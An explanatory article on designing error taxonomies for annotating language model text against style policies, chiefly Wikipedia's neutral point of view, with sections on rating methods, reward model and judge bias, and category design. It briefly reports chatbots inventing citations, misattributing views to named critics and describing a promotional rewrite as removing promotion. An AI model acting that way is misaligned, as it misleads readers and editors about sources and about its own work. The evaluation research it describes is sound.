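# Fine-grained error taxonomies for judging language model text against style policies

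## What is an error taxonomy for a style policy, and why not use one overall score?

A style policy is a written standard for the tone, attribution and framing of a text. Encyclopedias and newspapers have long had such policies, and chatbot developers now write them for the output of their language models. An error taxonomy breaks a style policy down into named defects, such as opinion in the writer's own voice or a claim with no identifiable source. People or other models can then mark each defect where it occurs. The simpler alternative is for an annotator to give the whole text one overall score, such as three out of five.

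Wikipedia's policy of neutral point of view, or NPOV, is a convenient example of a style policy, because it is public and editors have argued over its hard cases for more than twenty years. It obliges them to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published on a topic "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, a white paper from the Wikimedia Foundation and Northwestern University, counted 126 language editions with such a policy, out of more than 300, and they warn that the editions interpret and enforce it differently. The English version has five working principles:

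1. Opinions do not appear as facts. An article may report that named critics call a singer the greatest of her time, but it may not call her the greatest.
2. Seriously contested claims do not appear as facts. Where reliable sources conflict, the writer treats each claim as the opinion of whoever made it.
3. Facts do not appear as opinions. "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" breaks this rule, because it makes a settled matter look open.
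4. The language is nonjudgmental. It neither sympathises with the subject nor disparages it.
5. The text shows the relative prominence of opposing views. A fringe position does not get the same standing as the majority's.

Johnson and colleagues divide the policy into tone and due weight, and consider due weight harder to assess. They explain that NPOV requires an impartial summary of the sources, so an article can be quite negative about its subject if the reliable sources are. People often misread the policy as requiring a middle position. An annotator therefore cannot always tell from the wording alone whether a sentence complies. For example, "The reform failed" complies only if the sources agree that it did.

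### What the labels record

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a planned dam, and the answer includes the sentence "Experts agree that the government must stop this reckless project." A reader using a five-point scale might give the answer a two, from which the developer learns only that something is wrong. An annotator using an error taxonomy would mark "Experts agree" as vague attribution, "reckless" as editorialising and "must stop" as advocacy-like language. Each mark is a label, and the exact words it covers are its span. The annotator may also record a severity, a grade for how serious that instance is. A codebook defines the categories and gives examples and tests for doubtful cases.

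Evaluators of machine translation have worked this way for years. In their framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators highlight each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators are told that more precise spans make the annotation more informative. Evaluators often convert severity to a number. For example, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) uses a weight of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Choosing such weights requires judging how much each error matters, and whoever applies a style policy must do the same, for example by deciding how many loaded adjectives are as bad as one call to action.

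Marking spans works better for some of the five NPOV principles than for others. An annotator can underline a loaded adjective, but if the writer left out the main opposing view, there is nothing to underline, so the label has to apply to the whole text.

### Two uses for the labels

Developers can use the labels to train a model and to measure what is still wrong with it afterwards.

For training, the developer samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses the error labels to rank them. Two outputs for one prompt, with one marked as better, form a preference pair. Many such pairs can train a reward model, which reads a text and returns a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the pairs mostly come from overall judgements rather than error labels.

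For measurement, the developer wants to know how common each defect is in the model's output. A defect's prevalence is the share of texts or sentences that contain it, and a residual failure is a defect that remains after training. In both uses, a model judge can replace some or all of the human readers. A model judge is a language model instructed to label or score another model's text.

Annotation mistakes affect rankings and measurements differently. If annotators overlook half of the loaded words in every output, the cleaner of two outputs will still usually rank higher, so the preference pair remains useful, but the measured number of loaded words will be half the true number. A ranking is still usable when mistakes fall evenly on all outputs, but not when they favour one style of writing, which is common.

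### What an overall score leaves out

A preference pair shows which text an annotator chose but not why, so researchers have tried to recover the reasons. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) prompts a language model to infer what probably led annotators to each choice, under five headings that include style and tone. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the headings in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding recurrent features in data, and reports that a small number of features that people can interpret account for most of the preference signal across seven preference datasets. Both methods reconstruct reasons that an annotator with a codebook would have recorded at the time.

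*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) directly tested what goes into an overall score. The language models in the study are now several generations old, so its error rates are outdated, but its findings about human readers are less so.

The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by four language models and some by people. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to whether each text contained each of ten types of error, including factual error, refusal of a reasonable request, repetition, wrong format and inconsistency with the material in the prompt. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and sets the weights of uninformative errors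 to zero. Each error's weight estimates how many points a text loses when it contains that error.

Hosking and colleagues report that a refusal lowered a text's overall score by 0.95 of a point, a formatting failure by 0.76, irrelevance by 0.60, repetition by 0.53, a factual error by 0.35, and inconsistency with the prompt by 0.21. A formatting failure therefore lowered the score more than a factual error and an inconsistency combined. The other four error types got no weight. The researchers attribute this to the errors being rare, which is plausible for harmful content. But their table shows self-contradiction in about 1.6% of texts and refusal in only 1.9%, so rarity is probably not the full explanation.

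Factual errors may have received a low weight because readers noticed and forgave them, or because readers never noticed them. Noisy labels may also have lowered the weight, since noise in a predictor usually pulls its weight towards zero and the labels were noisier for facts than for refusals (agreement beyond chance was 0.64 against 0.94). The design cannot separate these explanations, but a second experiment suggests that readers missed the errors through inattention.

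For this one they instructed the models to write in different tones, and kept the instructions hidden from the annotators. One instruction called for cautious and uncertain answers, another for answers that were authoritative, assertive and persuasive. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 texts themselves, as an estimate of the true error rate. Leaving out refusals, the results for factual errors were these:

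| Tone the model was told to use | Share that crowdworkers marked as false | Share that the researchers marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the ordinary texts and nearly all of them in the assertive ones. They also ranked the texts in the reverse of the researchers' order, judging the cautious texts the least accurate when these were the most accurate, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Labels like these would mismeasure how common errors are and put the wrong text first in a preference pair. The right-hand column calls for some caution because the researchers knew their own hypothesis. Also, if the 300 texts were spread evenly over the five instructions, each figure rests on sixty texts or fewer, and the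 gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. The gap between the columns is far too large to be explained by a difference of a few texts.

Assertiveness also correlated positively with the overall score (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues note that they cannot say which causes which. The result is awkward for a style policy because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and NPOV forbids persuasion in a dispute. Penalizing all assertiveness would not help, since the third principle requires writers to state settled facts plainly. The policy needs to distinguish confident statements of settled fact from confident statements of disputed opinion, and a single score cannot record that distinction.

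### What later work has found

Reward models, which now stand in for human raters, still favor confident wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Removing one direction from a model's internal representation reduced this bias considerably, so it seems to be among the easier ones to repair.

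Model judges have a similar weakness, though its size depends on the set-up. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), an index of how far verdicts followed the more assertive candidate stayed below about 0.15 with one prompting method and exceeded 0.9 with another, while the absolute shift in outcomes was at most about 0.14. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for seven biases, including confidence, which it tests by setting assertive wrong answers against hedged correct ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that model judges' preferences differ most from people's on length and vagueness.

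An overall preference can also hide a specific attribute that readers notice. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred them in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other. A developer who wanted natural prose and looked only at preferences would have missed that the AI answers usually seemed less human-like.

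Hosking and colleagues also suggested that RLHF itself makes models more assertive, but the evidence for this is thinner. They presented it as preliminary, and the two models they compared differed in other ways too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model, and its expressed confidence rose only when they added a penalty for length. With the penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. This suggests that penalising a single flaw can introduce others.

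### The case for one overall judgement

An overall score is cheaper to collect than error annotations. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give overall scores to a pair of texts and £0.60 to check the pair for errors, even though the check required only yes-or-no answers, without spans or severities. Even researchers who favour error annotation economise. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* uses MQM for its main results but a plain numerical rating for its secondary tests, because the rating is "cheaper and less time consuming".

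Error marks are also subject to bias. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that answered a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less true. Apparently they decided that the text was bad and then found faults to match. The researchers think precise instructions and trained annotators would reduce the effect.

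Training may explain part of the credit that error taxonomies get. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of translation, found that error annotation with MQM correlated poorly with crowdworkers' overall scores and changed the conclusions about which systems were better. But experts did the MQM annotation, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the error categories.

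An error taxonomy can also miss qualities that its codebook doesn't name. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) tested whether evaluators could recognise published human translations of literature as better than machine output. Student evaluators who used MQM rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine's, or worse. With best-worst scaling, where evaluators pick the best and the worst of a set, the human translations came out ahead 80–100% of the time. The machine translations were more literal and less varied, which a list of errors easily misses. A taxonomy for a style policy can have the same problem. A text can avoid loaded words and unnamed experts but still clearly take a side through its selection and order of facts, and someone who reads the text as a whole may notice this.

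A developer can collect both error labels and an overall score. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), annotators of literary translations first mark spans with a type and a severity, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. But Hosking and colleagues found that annotators who had just checked a text for listed errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. If the overall score is meant to catch what the categories miss, it should come from readers who did not label the errors.

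## What counts as editorialising, vague attribution or advocacy-like language?

Editorialising presents the writer's own judgement or interpretation in the voice of the text. Vague attribution credits a claim to sources that the reader cannot identify. Advocacy-like language urges or promotes a position where the style policy asks for description. An annotator using only these definitions will soon find sentences that seem to fit two categories or none, so each category also needs a clear example, a near miss and a test.

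### Where the definitions come from

A 2012 copy of Wikipedia's guideline *Manual of Style/Words to watch* lists "legendary", "visionary", "world-class" and similar words as puffery. Its example calls Bob Dylan a brilliant songwriter and the defining figure of the 1960s counterculture. The corrected version says that *Time* magazine included Dylan in its list of the century's most important people and quotes what the magazine called him, so the praise remains but readers can see that it comes from *Time*.

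Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, studied what editors remove in practice. They searched the revision histories of 7,464 articles that were or had been in a neutrality dispute, and kept the short edits whose comments mentioned "POV" or "NPOV", which left 16,819 edits apparently made to remove bias. In a sample of 100, 57 edits removed what they call framing bias and 43 removed epistemological bias.

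Framing bias comes from words that praise, condemn or take one side in a dispute. One editor changed "fantastic reproductions" of a painter's work to "accurate reproductions", and another changed "liberated" to "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces in Jerusalem. Epistemological bias affects how true a claim appears. "He realized that the tax was unfair" presents the unfairness as fact, while "he claimed" suggests that the tax may have been fair. A verb can also imply more than the sources support. "Murdered", unlike "killed", implies that the killing was unlawful and planned.

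The same verb can be right in one article and wrong in another. In an article about a conspiracy theory, an editor replaced "pointed out" with "said". Elsewhere, an editor added "points out" before a statement that slavery was horrible and cruel. Recasens and colleagues explain that wording can presuppose a claim without being biased if reliable sources accept the claim, but is biased if only one side does.

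Their two classes leave out open advocacy. They note that sentences such as "I believe that..." are uncommon on Wikipedia, where editors are already trying to avoid bias. Usually no editor reviews a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, so a taxonomy for chatbots needs a category for open advocacy.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) sorts biased sentences, many of them from the news, into 38 types. A reader must be able to recognise each type from a sentence or short passage, without outside sources. The type "Opinionated", opinion presented as fact, is the same as editorialising. "Vagueness" is wider than vague attribution, since it covers catch-all words such as "factors" as well as unnamed "experts". The nearest type to advocacy-like language is "Ideological", explicit support for an ideology, but none of the 38 is simply a call to action. Menzner and Leidner's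 own detection tool had already flagged more than half of the 26,464 sentences, so the table may omit kinds of bias that the tool misses.

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing is probably the richest collection of examples from language models. Volunteers were still updating it in October 2026. They describe the page as a set of observations rather than rules, and they ask editors not to treat the signs as the problem itself. Some of the listed patterns, such as excessive boldface, are common in chatbot text but don't breach NPOV, so anyone who builds a taxonomy from the page has to check the policy to decide which patterns are defects.

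### Tests for the three categories

A good first test for editorialising is to delete the phrase and check whether the reader loses any information that a source could confirm. Deleting "unfortunately" from "The council unfortunately closed the library in 2019" removes only the writer's regret, so the word gets the label. In "The council closed the county's oldest library in 2019", the word "oldest" may sound like a complaint, but it doesn't get the label because a source can confirm it. "The novelist Ada Brink called the closure a disgrace" doesn't get the label either, because the writer reports Brink's judgement without adding their own.

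Interpretation counts as editorialising even when it contains no obvious praise or blame. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing lists many sentences in which a chatbot states a fact and then adds a comment beginning with an "-ing" verb. For example, an article on the Algerian town of Douéra gave the population from a census and added "creating a lively community within its borders". A census does not measure liveliness, and cutting the clause loses no information.

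The deletion test is sometimes not enough to identify editorialising. Deleting "at the present time" often loses no information, but the phrase is padding, not opinion, so the annotator must also ask whether a phrase evaluates or interprets anything. Other words combine a fact with a judgement and can't simply be deleted, such as "murdered" in "He murdered three policemen". The annotator can replace it with the plainest alternative, "killed", which removes the claim that the killings were unlawful and planned. If a court convicted the man of murder, "murdered" is accurate and gets no label.

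An attribution is vague if readers can't tell from the sentence, the surrounding text or the references who holds the view. "Critics argue that the regulator rushed its approval" fails this test if no critic is identified anywhere, but passes if the next sentence names two of them and cites what they wrote. "Most of the 400 doctors in the association's 2024 survey opposed the change" also passes because readers can find out exactly which group it means, even though it names nobody.

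An attribution can also be vague or wrong about the number of sources. The volunteers report that chatbots write "scholars" or "several publications" when they cite only one source, and an annotator will notice this only by counting the references.

The right way to fix a vague attribution is to name the people who hold the claim if it is disputed, and to remove the attribution if the claim is settled, such as that the Earth is round.

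An attribution can name a source and still be false. According to the volunteers, chatbots that search the web may credit an interpretation to a named critic who said nothing of the kind. In August 2025, someone edited an article on an Adelaide restaurant to cite ABC News coverage as evidence of its reputation, but the reference did not exist. Such a sentence passes the "Who?" test, so it needs a separate label for unsupported attribution, which the annotator can apply only after checking the source.

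To test for advocacy-like language, the annotator asks who wants whom to do what. "Parliament must repeal the law" gets the label because the demand comes from the text itself. "The teachers' union wants parliament to repeal the law" does not, because it reports someone else's demand. "Under the 2011 act, the minister must publish the accounts" doesn't get the label either, because "must" describes a legal duty. A question can also be advocacy, as in "Isn't it time for parliament to act?"

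A writer editorialises by passing judgement and advocates by asking for action or support. "The law is unjust" is therefore editorialising, even though a campaigner might say it. The annotator also needs to see the user's request, because someone who asks a chatbot for a campaign speech wants advocacy, and a sensible policy would allow it.

### Categories that annotators may confuse with these

Four other categories lie close enough to cause trouble.

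| Category | Clear case | Near miss | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional wording | "The hotel boasts breathtaking views." | "The hotel has five stars in the national grading scheme." | Would an advertiser prefer this wording to a plainer version with the same facts? |
| Loaded term | "The minister defended the land grab." | "The court convicted him of terrorism." | Would people on both sides of the dispute accept the word as a description? |
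| Unsupported significance claim | "The new timetable marked a turning point for the region." | "After the new timetable, passenger numbers doubled." | What changed as a result, and which source says so? |
| False balance | "Experts are divided over whether the Earth is round." | "Economists disagree about the effects of the minimum wage." | Do the reliable sources give the positions the standing that the sentence gives them? |

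Promotional wording is a kind of editorialising, since words like "breathtaking" express a judgement. A separate category is useful because the likely cause is borrowed advertising language, and plain description usually fixes the sentence. The corresponding type in the *Table of Media Bias Elements*, "Commercial", is narrower because it covers only advertisement for commercial interests, whereas a chatbot can describe a town in promotional language without any commercial interest being involved.

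Loaded terms seem very common. One-sided terms such as "liberated" accounted for 38 of the 100 edits that Recasens and colleagues classified, more than any other subtype. When Menzner and Leidner labelled a random sample of 155 biased sentences, framing was the most frequent of their six families of bias, and word choice was the most frequent type of framing. Loaded terms are often nouns or verbs that the sentence needs, so replacing them works better than deleting them.

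Unlike promotional wording, claims of significance can appear in text about almost any subject, including ones nobody would advertise. One addition to an article on Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, described how the Spanish had changed the spelling of its name, then presented this as evidence of the "enduring legacy of the community's resistance". In a draft about an aircraft engine, a claim about the engine's place in the history of aviation followed the statement that it "saw only limited application".

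False balance is hard to recognise because the wording sounds neutral. Menzner and Leidner define it as presenting a true option and a false one as equal. This definition fits poorly with their rule that readers must be able to recognise every type without outside sources. Most readers know that the Earth is round, but an annotator would have to look up which side has the better evidence in a dispute over a new drug.

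### A marked paragraph

The following text about an imaginary city contains most of these defects. The spans are in bold.

> In 2021 Port Ellery introduced a daily charge for driving into the city centre, **marking a pivotal moment in its history**. The **much-needed** scheme covers the **vibrant** harbour district. **Experts say** that it has cut traffic by 12%. Ines Halloran, who runs the city's transport department, called that result "remarkable". The motorists' association **claims** that shops have lost trade, and the council plans to publish sales figures in May. Other cities **must now find the courage to follow**.

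| Span | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "marking a pivotal moment in its history" | Unsupported significance claim | No source says that the charge was pivotal, and deleting the clause loses no fact. |
| "much-needed" | Editorialising, or advocacy-like language | The text judges that the city needed the scheme, which is close to recommending it. |
| "vibrant" | Promotional wording | The word suits a brochure and tells the reader nothing about the district. |
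| "Experts say" | Vague attribution | Somebody measured the traffic, and the text does not reveal who. |
| "claims" | Loaded term | The verb casts doubt on the motorists, while the unnamed experts "say". |
| "must now find the courage to follow" | Advocacy-like language | The text itself tells other cities what to do. |

"Much-needed" could defensibly be labelled either editorialising or advocacy, because it expresses the writer's opinion of the scheme and calling a policy needed also supports it. Asking who wants whom to do what slightly favours editorialising, since the scheme already exists and the writer isn't asking anyone to act. If the council were still debating the charge, "much-needed" would be an argument for voting yes, and advocacy would be the better label. Menzner and Leidner allow several types on the same sentence, so an annotator following their rules would not have to choose.

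"Remarkable" is not labelled, although it is as favourable as "vibrant", because the text attributes it to a named person and mentions that she runs the department responsible, so readers can allow for her interest. The label on "claims" is the most debatable. Some annotators would regard it as an ordinary verb of speech, and a sceptical verb might be fair if the motorists' figures had turned out to be false. It is labelled because the text gives no reason to doubt the motorists more than the experts.

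### Why a word list is not enough

Searching for suspect words is an unreliable substitute for using annotators. Recasens and colleagues took 230 sentences in which an editor had replaced a single word to remove bias, and tested how often different methods could find that word. Searching for words on the 2013 version of Wikipedia's list of words to avoid found it in 10% of the sentences, compared with 2% for random guessing. A statistical model that also used grammar and neighbouring words found it in 34%.

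The researchers also compiled their own list of 654 words that editors had removed from at least two articles for neutrality. The list barely improved the model, probably because it fitted the training articles too closely. Many of the words were specific to particular controversies.

People did not do much better than the model. Ten crowdworkers looked at each sentence after seeing a definition and two examples. Their most popular answer was correct 37% of the time, and individual answers were correct 30% of the time. Any two workers chose the same word in about 41% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

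These figures understate how well people and models recognise bias, because only the word that one editor had replaced counted as correct. In the sentence "Some Christians eschew orthodox theology", the crowdworkers and the model both chose "eschew", which sounds negative, but the editor had changed "orthodox" to "mainstream trinitarian". "Orthodox" looks harmless to anyone who does not know that Christians dispute which theology is orthodox. Words that are loaded only within a particular topic were the hardest for both the people and the model, which suggests that annotators need to know something about the dispute.

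A word list also flags sentences that comply with the policy. The 2012 guideline on words to watch allows phrases such as "experts say" when proper attribution follows. "Experts say that the bridge is unsafe" is therefore acceptable if the paragraph then names two engineers and summarises their reports. A judgement can also be clearly attributed, as when an article reports that a judge called a company's conduct reckless. A filter that removed "reckless" would delete an accurate and possibly important fact about the case.

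Lists of phrases also go out of date. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, older models such as GPT-4 were more blatantly positive, while newer ones are subtler and tend to avoid superlatives such as "the best". By October 2026, one of the most common signs was a vague expression of connection. For example, a chatbot might write that "sources identified" someone as "associated with leadership" of a company when the person was its chief executive. A search for "experts say" would miss this, but an annotator checking who made the claim would notice that "sources" doesn't identify anyone.

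Formulaic emphasis on media coverage was also among the most common signs. A chatbot may list the magazines and broadcasters that have featured a person but say little about what they reported. The sentence names each outlet, so its attribution isn't vague, but its purpose is to impress the reader. "Promotional wording" is probably the right label, even if no single word in the sentence is promotional.

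### What Wikipedia editors noticed in model text

Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) give a similar account in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, based on interviews with 16 Wikipedia editors who had used language models in their edits. They report that the models often breached NPOV by being too positive or promotional. One experienced editor gave "it's one of the best" and "there are so many possibilities" as typical phrases, and found the problem worst when he asked for text from scratch. Another found the output too positive and described his revisions as neutralising it. A third noticed English expressions that are unusual on Wikipedia and edited the output heavily before publishing.

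Newcomers had more trouble. Other editors criticised one of them for "promotional and essay-like" articles. Another newcomer told Zhou and colleagues that he could read a chatbot's draft several times and not know what to remove until an experienced editor pointed it out. An annotator who doesn't know the policy may have the same trouble, because fluent promotional prose can look like good writing to someone who hasn't learned why an encyclopedia avoids it.

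Sixteen interviews cannot show how often models write like this. Most of the editors had used ChatGPT, and their experience was with models from 2025 or earlier. But the volunteers who maintain the advice page, which has examples from as late as August 2026, still report that models struggle to keep a neutral tone even when prompted to write in an encyclopedic style. They mention a rewrite that introduced a promotional tone but was described in its summary as removing one.

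Neither group complains much about open political advocacy. This may be because the editors were mostly writing about subjects such as people, places and companies, where the main temptation is to praise. A chatbot that answers questions about abortion or immigration could have a different mix of defects from the one found on Wikipedia.

### Tone and due weight

Nearly all the defects in the Port Ellery paragraph are of tone, which annotators can usually point to in the text. Annotators can judge due weight, the other half of NPOV, only if they know what the reliable sources contain.

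A German newspaper report that Menzner and Leidner discuss shows how hard it can be to detect slant from the text alone. It said that in a survey about the public broadcaster ARD, only half of the respondents thought its programmes politically balanced, while 22% thought they tended to the left. Apart from "only", an annotator would find hardly any word to mark in that sentence. But the newspaper had left out the 19% who considered ARD conservative, and the German Press Council reprimanded it. An attentive annotator might notice that the figures leave more than a quarter of respondents unaccounted for, but could learn what those people thought only from the survey.

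Johnson and colleagues argue that researchers cannot assess neutrality in isolation, because any finding of bias compares a text with another representation of the same information, and the choice of baseline affects the result. Neutrality also depends on the topic. The belief that the Earth is flat should get no undue prominence in an article about the Earth, but it can have its own article. An annotator also cannot mark a passage down simply because its source takes a side. A government website may give only the official view and still be highly reliable about what that view is.

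They add that a single edit may look biased even when the edits together produce a balanced article. A span has the same limitation, since a paragraph of only objections to a policy may be a fair part of an answer whose previous paragraph set out the benefits. Menzner and Leidner restrict their table to short passages for practical reasons and leave out article-level bias, such as what a writer puts first or buries in the middle.

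Some spans do give evidence about weight. "Experts are divided" is a claim about the state of opinion that an annotator can check, and a text that uses "says" for one side and "claims" for the other treats them unequally. But most failures of weight don't appear in any span. A writer could repair every marked span in the Port Ellery paragraph by naming the study behind the 12%, changing "claims" to "says" and deleting the other marked spans. If three independent studies had found that the charge was ruining local shops, the repaired paragraph would still mislead readers, and no span label would show it.

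## How is a set of error categories designed?

The labels in the Port Ellery paragraph came partly from Wikipedia's policy, partly from the corrections its editors make and partly from their notes on chatbot habits. A developer with a new style policy has no such history, but can derive categories from the policy text, study what experts change in a draft, interview experts, or ask a language model to sort the failures it finds. Each method tends to miss something, so combining them usually makes sense.

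### Deriving categories from the policy

The simplest method is to list the ways a text could break each rule in the policy. In Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, the rule against presenting opinions as facts gives the category "editorialising", and the rule about the prominence of opposing views gives "false balance". Anyone who disputes a label can then look up the rule behind it. This method can also produce a category for missing viewpoints, an error that someone correcting a draft might never notice.

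People who write policies mostly think of the failures they have already seen. NPOV forbids a comment about a "lively community" after a census figure, but its five principles wouldn't lead a designer to expect chatbots to add such comments to so many sentences. A category taken directly from the rule would be too general for annotators to know what to look for.

Designers who fix a list of error categories before reading the outputs can miss some kinds of error. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four recent models understood Saudi dialect, using 31 questions about Saudi expressions and customs. The researchers began with six error categories: hallucination, omission, ambiguous framing, cultural misattribution, irrelevant addition and rendering failure (garbled text). They added categories for formatting, language mixing and instruction violation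 after finding recurring problems that didn't fit the original six. Models laid out answers badly, drifted into formal Arabic or English, or failed to do what the question asked.

Annotators recorded 466 errors and put 76 of them, about 16%, in the three new categories. The true share may be higher, since they could not use the new categories on the earliest responses. A list derived from a policy may also miss some kinds of error unless someone tests it on real outputs first.

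### Studying what experts change

Editors who correct a draft reveal objections they might never have thought to list. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) used such corrections to build LAMP, a collection of 1,057 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers edited. About 80% of the writing instructions came from literary fiction, and the rest from travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old.

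LAMP's categories came from a smaller study that the researchers ran first. Eight writers with graduate training in creative writing each edited 25 paragraphs. They highlighted whatever they thought was wrong, rewrote it and named the problem in their own words. This produced about 1,600 edits and 50 different names, many of which meant much the same thing. One writer's "Show don't tell", for example, matched another's "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers grouped the names independently, then compared and merged their groups. They kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had contributed to it, which left seven:

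1. Cliché: a phrase or image that has lost its effect through overuse.
2. Unnecessary or redundant exposition: text that repeats something or explains what readers can infer.
3. Purple prose: ornate language that conveys little.
4. Poor sentence structure: run-on or overlong sentences and missing transitions.
5. Lack of specificity and detail: generalities where the reader needs something concrete.
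6. Awkward word choice and phrasing: ill-fitting words, unclear pronouns and similar faults.
7. Tense inconsistency: unintended shifts between past, present and future.

Eighteen writers, three of them from the first study, then edited the full set of 1,057 paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits and had to choose one of the seven categories for each. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20% and exposition for 18%. Clichés accounted for 17%, although the prompt included an instruction to avoid them.

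The writers in the larger study could no longer name new categories, so their edits show how often each of the seven problems occurred but not whether there were others. The four-writer threshold keeps one person's dislikes out of the taxonomy, but it may also exclude violations of a style policy that only someone who knows the subject would notice, as when a Wikipedia editor saw that using "orthodox" favored one side in a dispute among Christians.

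Edits also depend on the editors' goals. These writers wanted better prose, so none of the seven categories concerns attribution or fairness, and well-written propaganda could pass all of them. Only 8% of the edits added at least 40 characters without deleting any, so this method is also unlikely to reveal much about what a draft leaves out. Developers who use this method for a style policy should therefore recruit editors who know the policy and give them the sources as well as the draft.

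### Interviewing experts

An edit shows that an expert objected to a phrase, but often not why. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts to try to capture their reasons, then used the interviews to build an automated judge of political neutrality. They argue that developers need independent evaluators. They all work for Forum AI, a company whose business is evaluating AI systems, so their results come from the company testing its own method.

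The interviewers showed senior practitioners model outputs, rather than asking only for general principles. They asked what the experts noticed in each output, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. Experts from different professions disagreed about hard cases but tended to reason in the same order. They first decided what kind of answer the prompt called for, then considered how the model had handled the prompt's assumptions, and then judged the content. A small internal group turned the transcripts into written editorial standards and revised them against examples until outside experts could apply them consistently.

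The standards for neutrality form a flowchart. An annotator first decides what type of prompt the user wrote, then applies the rules for that type. Purely factual questions have their own standard, and the rules for the other types are roughly as follows (the example prompts are invented):

| Type of prompt | Example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Write a speech in favour of a fuel tax." | It makes the case. Refusing to do so is a failure of neutrality. |
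| Loaded | "Why did the council waste millions on the tram?" | It corrects the loaded premise without overcorrecting. |
| Normative | "Should sixteen-year-olds vote?" | It presents the positions in a balanced way and doesn't steer the user towards one. |
| Open-ended | "What did the trade deal do for farmers?" | It calls the issue nuanced only if the content is complex, and never to disguise a one-sided answer. |

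Each rule has a name, examples that pass and fail, and a test in which the annotator removes or substitutes words. The annotator follows a flowchart to decide whether an answer is approximately neutral, then uses a second flowchart to classify failing answers as left-leaning or right-leaning in American terms.

Next, the company built a gold set, a collection of responses whose labels it treats as correct. Most of the experts who labelled it had not helped write the standards. Two of them labelled each response independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers then adjusted a model judge to match the gold set's labels as closely as they could. They kept the standards fixed at this stage, so nobody could redefine neutrality to suit the judge.

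The two experts rated about 160 responses that the engineers had not used for tuning. The company required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on neutrality was 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.83, so the true figure could be below the minimum. Agreement on political lean was 0.65, which is below the minimum.

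The judge scored 0.86 on F1, which combines the share of its verdicts that were right with the share of the experts' verdicts it found. With passes and failures weighted equally, it scored 0.85. About 100 of the 159 responses had failed, but a judge that failed every response would have scored only about 0.5 on the equally weighted measure. The judge did well on yes-or-no verdicts, but these scores don't measure whether it failed an answer for the same reason as the experts. Someone who needs separate labels for vague attribution and false balance would have to test each label.

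It is also unclear how much the interviews contributed. Goldfarb and colleagues compared their judge with two that coding agents had built without expert guidance, but only on rating the quality of cited sources, not on neutrality. The expert-guided judge had a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.79 for spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the others. However, the agents had seen no expert labels and had revised their work only once, and the experts' own categories defined what a bad source was. Labelled examples might have closed much of the gap without any interviews.

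Interviews tend to miss problems that don't appear in the outputs the experts see, and concerns that nobody on the panel has. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have produced different standards.

### Asking a model to propose the categories

A language model can read far more outputs than a panel of experts. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model reads each faulty output alongside the prompt and a reference answer, and explains the most important problem. The model then goes through these explanations one at a time, assigning each problem to a category already on its list or naming and defining a new one. The result is a list of categories with a count for each.

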